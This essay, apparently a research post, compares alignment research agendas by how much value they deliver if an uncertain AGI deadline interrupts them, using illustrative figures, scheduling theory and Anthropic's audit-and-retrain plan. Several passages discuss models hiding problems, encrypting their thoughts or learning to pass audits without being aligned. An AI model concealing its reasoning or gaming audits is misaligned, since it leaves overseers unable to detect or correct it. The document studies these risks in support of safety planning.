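The dispute about the payoff curve mostly concerns the pragmatic program. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods "will definitely break at some point". One of his commenters explains that if developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the problem. Another adds that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disagrees, arguing that a tool that helped only with powerful systems short of superintelligence would still be worth the investment.

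This difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose a result counts only if it would help with an AI that hides its reasoning. Then only the pragmatic program's year-5 milestone and the ambitious program's last two milestones count. If the mean time to the deadline is five years, the ambitious program leads by 1.67 to 0.74. If the mean is two years, the pragmatic program leads even on this standard, by 0.16 to 0.12. The standard has the same weakness as judging research only by its limit case, since it gives no credit for catching problems in earlier models.

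The two sides disagree more openly about feasibility. A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of an AI in their head, since the AI has absorbed much of the detail of the world. Without that, nobody could rule out a hidden structure that invalidates an explanation. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the best reason for optimism: neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists have kept studying animals even though they haven't fully understood one either.

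In the example, with a mean of five years until the deadline, the ambitious program is worth as much as the pragmatic one if its chance of understanding a whole frontier model is 20% instead of 10%. With a mean of two years, the ambitious program is worth less even if all its milestones are certain to be reached on schedule, at 1.28 units against 1.72 for the pragmatic one.

If every milestone counts, the two programs are equally good when the mean time to the deadline is about 8.3 years, and the ambitious one is better when it is longer. AI labour could have the same effect as a later deadline. If it doubled the speed of both programs, a mean of five years would be equivalent to ten. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI progress. If that applied equally to interpretability, it would be just enough to make the ambitious program better at a mean of five years. At a mean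 of two years, both programs would need to go more than four times as fast. Gao and colleagues think sparse circuits would suit automated research because they give AI researchers simpler parts to work with.

Neither side wants everyone to work on one program, so the practical question is where the next researchers should go. Suppose adding 11% more people to the ambitious program could cut its completion times by 10%, and the same number of people could instead produce 11% more pragmatic tools of the same quality. If the mean time to the deadline is five years, they would add 0.37 units to either program, although the pragmatic program as a whole is worth 50% more. If the mean is two years, they would add 0.10 units to the ambitious program or 0.19 to the pragmatic one. The next researcher should therefore probably choose pragmatic work if the November forecasts are right, and could reasonably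 choose either if the deadline is about five years away.

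## Estimating a payoff curve, restructuring the work and reporting the result

The milestones and values in the interpretability example were invented. For a real agenda, someone has to get them from the people who do the work and the people who would use it. The whole estimate takes five steps:

1. Ask what people could use if work stopped after 1, 3, 5 or 10 years, who would use it, and for what.
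2. Give each usable result a value and a range of dates.
3. Multiply each value by the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then.
4. Find the break-even, where the ranking changes.
5. Report the ranking along with the assumption most likely to overturn it.

### Asking about unfinished work

The MTAIR team, whose race model treats research as all or nothing, proposed four questions that anyone can put to an agenda:

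- What does success look like, and how would it reduce the risk from AI?
- What does the agenda assume about how AI will develop?
- How long will it take, and how much does that depend on money or support?
- What would the work achieve if it succeeded only in part, including any effects on AI capabilities or on other safety agendas?

Only the last question is about the payoff curve, and the team doesn't answer it in their own example. For a made-up agenda, they state the kind of AI it assumes, how well the resulting AI should perform, and the chances of success, which reach 10% within 20 years without extra resources. They divide the chance of failure evenly among theoretical obstacles, project management and outside events. This is a good template for describing an end product, but every probability in it is about finishing, so a funder can't tell what the agenda would leave behind in the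 90% of cases where it fails.

If the end product is worth 10 units and the mean time to the deadline is five years, the agenda's 3.7% chance of finishing in time is worth 0.37 units. One usable result worth 1 unit, delivered in year 5, would add another 0.37. The template needs a line for each date when work might stop and one for each kind of failure. A project stopped by a theoretical obstacle might at least warn other teams, while one stopped by bad management might leave tools that somebody else could finish.

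Research funders have asked similar questions for decades. *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that DARPA, the US military's research agency, inherited from a former director, George Heilmeier. It includes questions about cost and about mid-term and final "exams", which MTAIR's list lacks, but none about partial success. A mid-term exam isn't a substitute, because a team can pass it by proving half its lemmas on schedule without producing anything that others can use.

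John Wentworth's post *The Plan* gives a better answer than MTAIR's template, for an agenda about as theoretical as Slow. He wants to resolve basic confusions about what an agent is, and then build an AI that learns human values. Along the way, he expects to find algorithms that identify the concepts a neural network uses, and he says engineers would apply them to interpretability. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months on the algorithms and then work mainly on that application.

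His dates were less reliable. In 2021 he expected to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the work in 2023 and 2024 was mostly on "natural latents", an improvement to the underlying mathematics. A range of several years would have been more realistic than six months.

Many teams won't have dates ready. *Safety timelines* describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for solving alignment. Very few had analysed that question before, and those who had gave forecasts that ended about 15 years out. A first answer may be little more than a guess, so it helps to ask the intended users separately whether they want the result and what they would do without it.

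### From answers to a number

Suppose Slow's team gives the illustrative answers below, with values that add up to Slow's 10 units. The chance of arriving in time assumes a constant hazard with a mean deadline of five years.

| If work stopped after | New usable result | Who would use it | Value added | Arrives in years | Chance in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Clear statement of the problem | AI researchers continuing the work | 0.1 | 0.5–1.5 | 82% | 0.08 |
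| 3 years | Definition of a trustworthy agent that software can check in simple cases | Teams building benchmarks | 0.3 | 2–4 | 55% | 0.17 |
| 5 years | Measure of trustworthiness for real models | Developers comparing training methods | 0.6 | 3–7 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 10 years | Training method for AI with narrow tasks | Developers of such systems | 1.5 | 8–12 | 14% | 0.21 |
| 15 years | Complete theory | Developers of any AI | 7.5 | 13–17 | 5% | 0.38 |

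Each chance is the average survival probability over the range of dates. Slow is worth a total of 1.07 units, about twice its binary value of 0.50. Almost two thirds of the total comes from interim results.

Fast's team has to answer the same questions. Suppose it would have a rough version of its test, worth 0.2 units, after one year and would add the other 0.8 units in year 2. Fast is then worth 0.70, so Slow ranks first.

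These figures assume that both teams will finish on schedule, which is rarely a safe assumption. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing spending proposals, warns that projects typically take longer, cost more and achieve less than their planners expect. It tells officials to correct for this at the outset, using their organisation's record of past forecasting errors. If both agendas take 50% longer than planned, Slow is worth 0.51 and Fast 0.59, and the ranking reverses. Few alignment groups have a long enough record to work out the right correction, so the estimate should include a test of how large an overrun would reverse the ranking.

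### Finding and reporting the break-even

British officials call a break-even value a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates one for an imaginary proposal, Willow, which costs £2 million at the start. Its benefits are worth £3.54 million in today's money and its other costs £0.96 million, so the initial cost could rise to £2.58 million before Willow stopped being worthwhile. An analyst can find this by rearranging the equation, or by changing the initial cost in a spreadsheet until the net value reaches zero.

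The same method works for Slow's lead over Fast, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting estimate | Fast ranks first if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to the deadline | 5 years | it is below 3.7 years |
| Overrun, the same for both agendas | none | it is above 35% |
| Value of Slow's interim results | as in the table | it is below 46% of the estimate |
| Value of Slow's complete theory | 7.5 units | it is below 0.33 units |
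| Fast's second project | none | it is at least 78% as good as the first |

Slow would still rank first if the complete theory lost 95% of its value. Supporters and critics of theoretical work tend to argue about that value, but debating whether it is 5 units or 10 would be a waste of time here. Either a second Fast project or a 35% overrun would put Fast ahead, and both are quite likely.

HM Treasury requires officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and to report them alongside the results. For Slow and Fast, a funder could write: "Slow ranks first, with 1.07 units to Fast's 0.70, if the deadline is five years away on average and both agendas run to schedule. Fast ranks first if its team has a good second project, or if both agendas overrun by more than about a third. If the deadline is two years away on average, Fast is worth twice as much as Slow." A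 reader who disagrees with the ranking can then see which assumption to dispute.

A switching value doesn't show how likely an assumption is to cross it, so the funder should judge that too. They should also round the figures, since a result of 1.07 built from five guesses looks more exact than it is. HM Treasury restricts this kind of comparison to options that serve the same objective. If Slow and Fast protect against different failures of AI, a funder may need both, whichever has the higher value.

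### Where the estimates go wrong

An agenda's supporters tend to claim benefits that nobody will receive. Their proposal lists "insights for interpretability" or "foundations for future training methods" without naming anyone who has asked for them. If each of Slow's interim results has only a 25% chance of being used, Slow falls to 0.55 units and Fast ranks first. A useful check is whether anyone outside the team has used its earlier results.

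Critics often make the opposite mistake and give unfinished work no value without considering whether it has any. This is hard to spot because the calculation only multiplies the value of the end product by the chance of finishing, so the zero is never stated as an assumption. Zero can be correct, for instance if the product fails when any part is missing, but a critic should explain why nobody would use the interim results.

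Two agendas may also claim the same benefit. Suppose Slow's measure of trustworthiness works only with a tool from an interpretability team. Each team can truthfully say that the measure would not exist without its work, but a funder who credits both with the full 0.6 units counts the benefit twice. A funder can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if either man had never lived. Measuring each man's contribution by what would have been lost without him would therefore give zero for both. Credit has been double counted if the claims add up to more than the whole result is worth, and valuing the agendas together before dividing the credit avoids this. If Slow got only half the credit for its results in years 5 and 10, it would be worth 0.85, which is still more than a single Fast project.

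Progress is also easy to confuse with value. After five years, Slow's team has done a third of the work, so a proportional payoff would be 3.3 units, but the team's own answers give 1.0. After ten years, the proportional payoff would be 6.7 and the team's answers give 2.5. Theorems proved, papers published and percentages complete all measure progress. They help predict whether the team will finish, which affects the dates in the table, but they belong in the value column only if somebody can use them.

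### Making research interruptible

If an agenda has a bad payoff curve, its team may be able to change it. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in programs that may need to give an answer before they finish, such as a planning program for a robot about to hit a wall. An interruptible algorithm can give its best answer so far at any moment, while a contract algorithm has to know its time budget in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, give the example of a program that fills in a table of partial answers and may reach the important entries only at the end. They point out that contract algorithms are often easier to build and to prove things about. A 15-year research plan with one product at the end is much like a contract algorithm.

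Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with a doubled time budget. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^k units of time finish at time 2^(k+1) − 1. The next run finishes at 2^(k+2) − 1, so an interruption before then comes less than four times 2^k units after the start, when the longest completed run is 2^k units. Someone who knew the time of the interruption could have used all of it for one run, which would be less than four times as long as the longest run completed by doubling. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the limit on this factor is b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5 or b = 3 and lowest at b = 2. No schedule can guarantee a factor below four.

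Instead of one 15-year project, a research team could do projects of 1, 2, 4 and 8 years in sequence, finishing in years 1, 3, 7 and 15. If the deadline comes just before year 15, the team still has the 4-year result, while the undivided project has produced nothing. Suppose a project's value is proportional to its length, so that the 15-year project is worth 10 units and the 8-year project 5.3, and each result replaces the one before it. With a mean deadline of five years, the series has an expected value of 1.37 units, against 0.50 for the undivided project under a binary payoff. With a mean of two years, the values are 0.59 and 0.006.

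The series of short projects is worth less than the undivided project when the deadline is late. A team that reaches year 15 has 5.3 units from the series instead of 10, and the undivided project is better if the mean time to the deadline is more than about 11 years. With a five-year mean, the series is better only if a project half as long keeps more than about 31% of the value.

A factor of four is the worst case. With a five-year mean, the longest finished project averages 2.1 years, so the team loses a factor of 2.4 compared with one that always knows the date. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a planner who knows the probability of every date can choose the length of the first run so that the average loss is at most a factor of about 2.77, and still never lose more than a factor of four. A single predicted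 date can cut the loss to a factor of 2 if it is exactly right, but a tiny error can push it back to almost 4. That is a good reason not to plan research to finish just before a forecaster's median, particularly when forecasts can move by a year or more in three months.

If two teams work on one agenda with projects of different lengths, the best possible guarantee also improves, from a factor of 4 to 2.6, by the formula that López-Ortiz and colleagues prove optimal. One team that divides its time between two agendas can guarantee only a factor of 6.75 relative to a team that knew both the date and which agenda would matter.

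#### When research cannot be scaled down

Researchers keep what they learned from earlier projects, while a computer starts each run from scratch, so research may lose less than these figures suggest. But doubling works only if a small version of the project is useful. If nothing shorter than five years produces a usable result, projects of 1, 2 and 4 years waste the first seven years. The team should start with the shortest useful project. A five-year project followed by a ten-year one is worth 1.39 units on the same assumptions as before, about the same as the full series. If the shortest useful project takes 15 years, or 25 years like Soares's chunks of serial work, no schedule can help.

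Sometimes a small project is possible but addresses a different problem. Wentworth compares this to trying to reach the Moon by gradually improving the range of gliders. He thinks researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to tell whether a small improvement is a step towards the goal. If he is right, a one-year version of Slow might be useful as a tool for today's models, but the two-year version that followed would be no closer to the complete theory.

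He proposes to keep working on the theory until AGI is 18 to 24 months away and then "slap something together" from whatever he understands by then. This leaves most of the time for the long project, but it depends on having that much warning. Suppose that, with two years' notice, Slow's team could turn whatever share of the theory it had into the same share of the final value. If the notice always came, Slow would be worth about 2.1 units with a five-year mean, compared with 1.37 for the doubling series. If it never came, Slow would be worth 0.50. So the plan is better than doubling only if the chance of notice is above about 54%.

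Anyone who accepts both Wentworth's threshold and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should already have started assembling something. *The Plan − 2025 Update* instead proposes staying with the foundations until "very late in the game", even on short timelines, because people's own understanding will limit how well they can use AI researchers and tell the AIs' real progress from nonsense. That is a reasonable argument for theory, but it makes the plan depend more on a handoff to AI researchers and less on having time to build anything.

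### Planning without a complete solution

AI companies have written safety plans that assume the deadline may come before anyone fully understands alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. Some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether they would be ready, so Shah and colleagues chose mostly rougher methods that developers can add to their current training methods. They call this an "anytime" approach because a company could put the protections in place quickly if it had to. The plan covers only the next few increases in scale and leaves the new risks from superintelligence for later.

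Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) goes further and calls it unlikely that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. It proposes that developers train a model as well as they can, then audit it with many largely independent methods, such as reading its internal computations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once a model passes, they release it but keep monitoring it, and look for the cause again if they see a warning sign.

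The plan rests on the hypotheses that this loop will end after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned. When Anthropic wrote, the evidence for these hypotheses was that nobody had seen a misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later gave some support to using several methods, because the model misbehaved only after researchers changed its activations.

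A calculation shows how much the number of methods matters. Suppose each method misses a misaligned model half the time, independently of the others, and never flags an aligned one. The table gives the chance that a model that has passed every audit is misaligned.

| Chance that a training attempt gives a misaligned model | No audits | Three methods | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 1.5% |
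| 90% | 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 61% |

If alignment is fairly easy, the first three methods provide most of the benefit, so work on them keeps much of its value even if the deadline interrupts it. If alignment is hard, the first three achieve very little and the next three achieve more. The payoff is then closer to the late-rising S-shaped curve, and a half-finished set of audits might mainly give developers false confidence.

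In practice the methods are not fully independent, and repeated attempts weaken them. Each time developers retrain a model because it failed an audit, they select slightly for models that can pass without being aligned. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every method could plausibly repeat this thousands of times without doing much damage, but that with two or three methods even a handful of attempts could be too many. The number of attempts is also evidence of how often training produces a misaligned model. With six methods, passing takes two attempts on average if half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and about nine if 90% do. A developer who passes on the ninth attempt should therefore be more worried than one who passes on the second.

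Anthropic says this approach means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that it will probably stop working once AI is far better than people at reasoning about AI safety. By then, Anthropic expects to have AI systems that can do much of the safety research themselves. The audits would have to keep those systems honest long enough for them to work on better methods, possibly including theories like Slow's.
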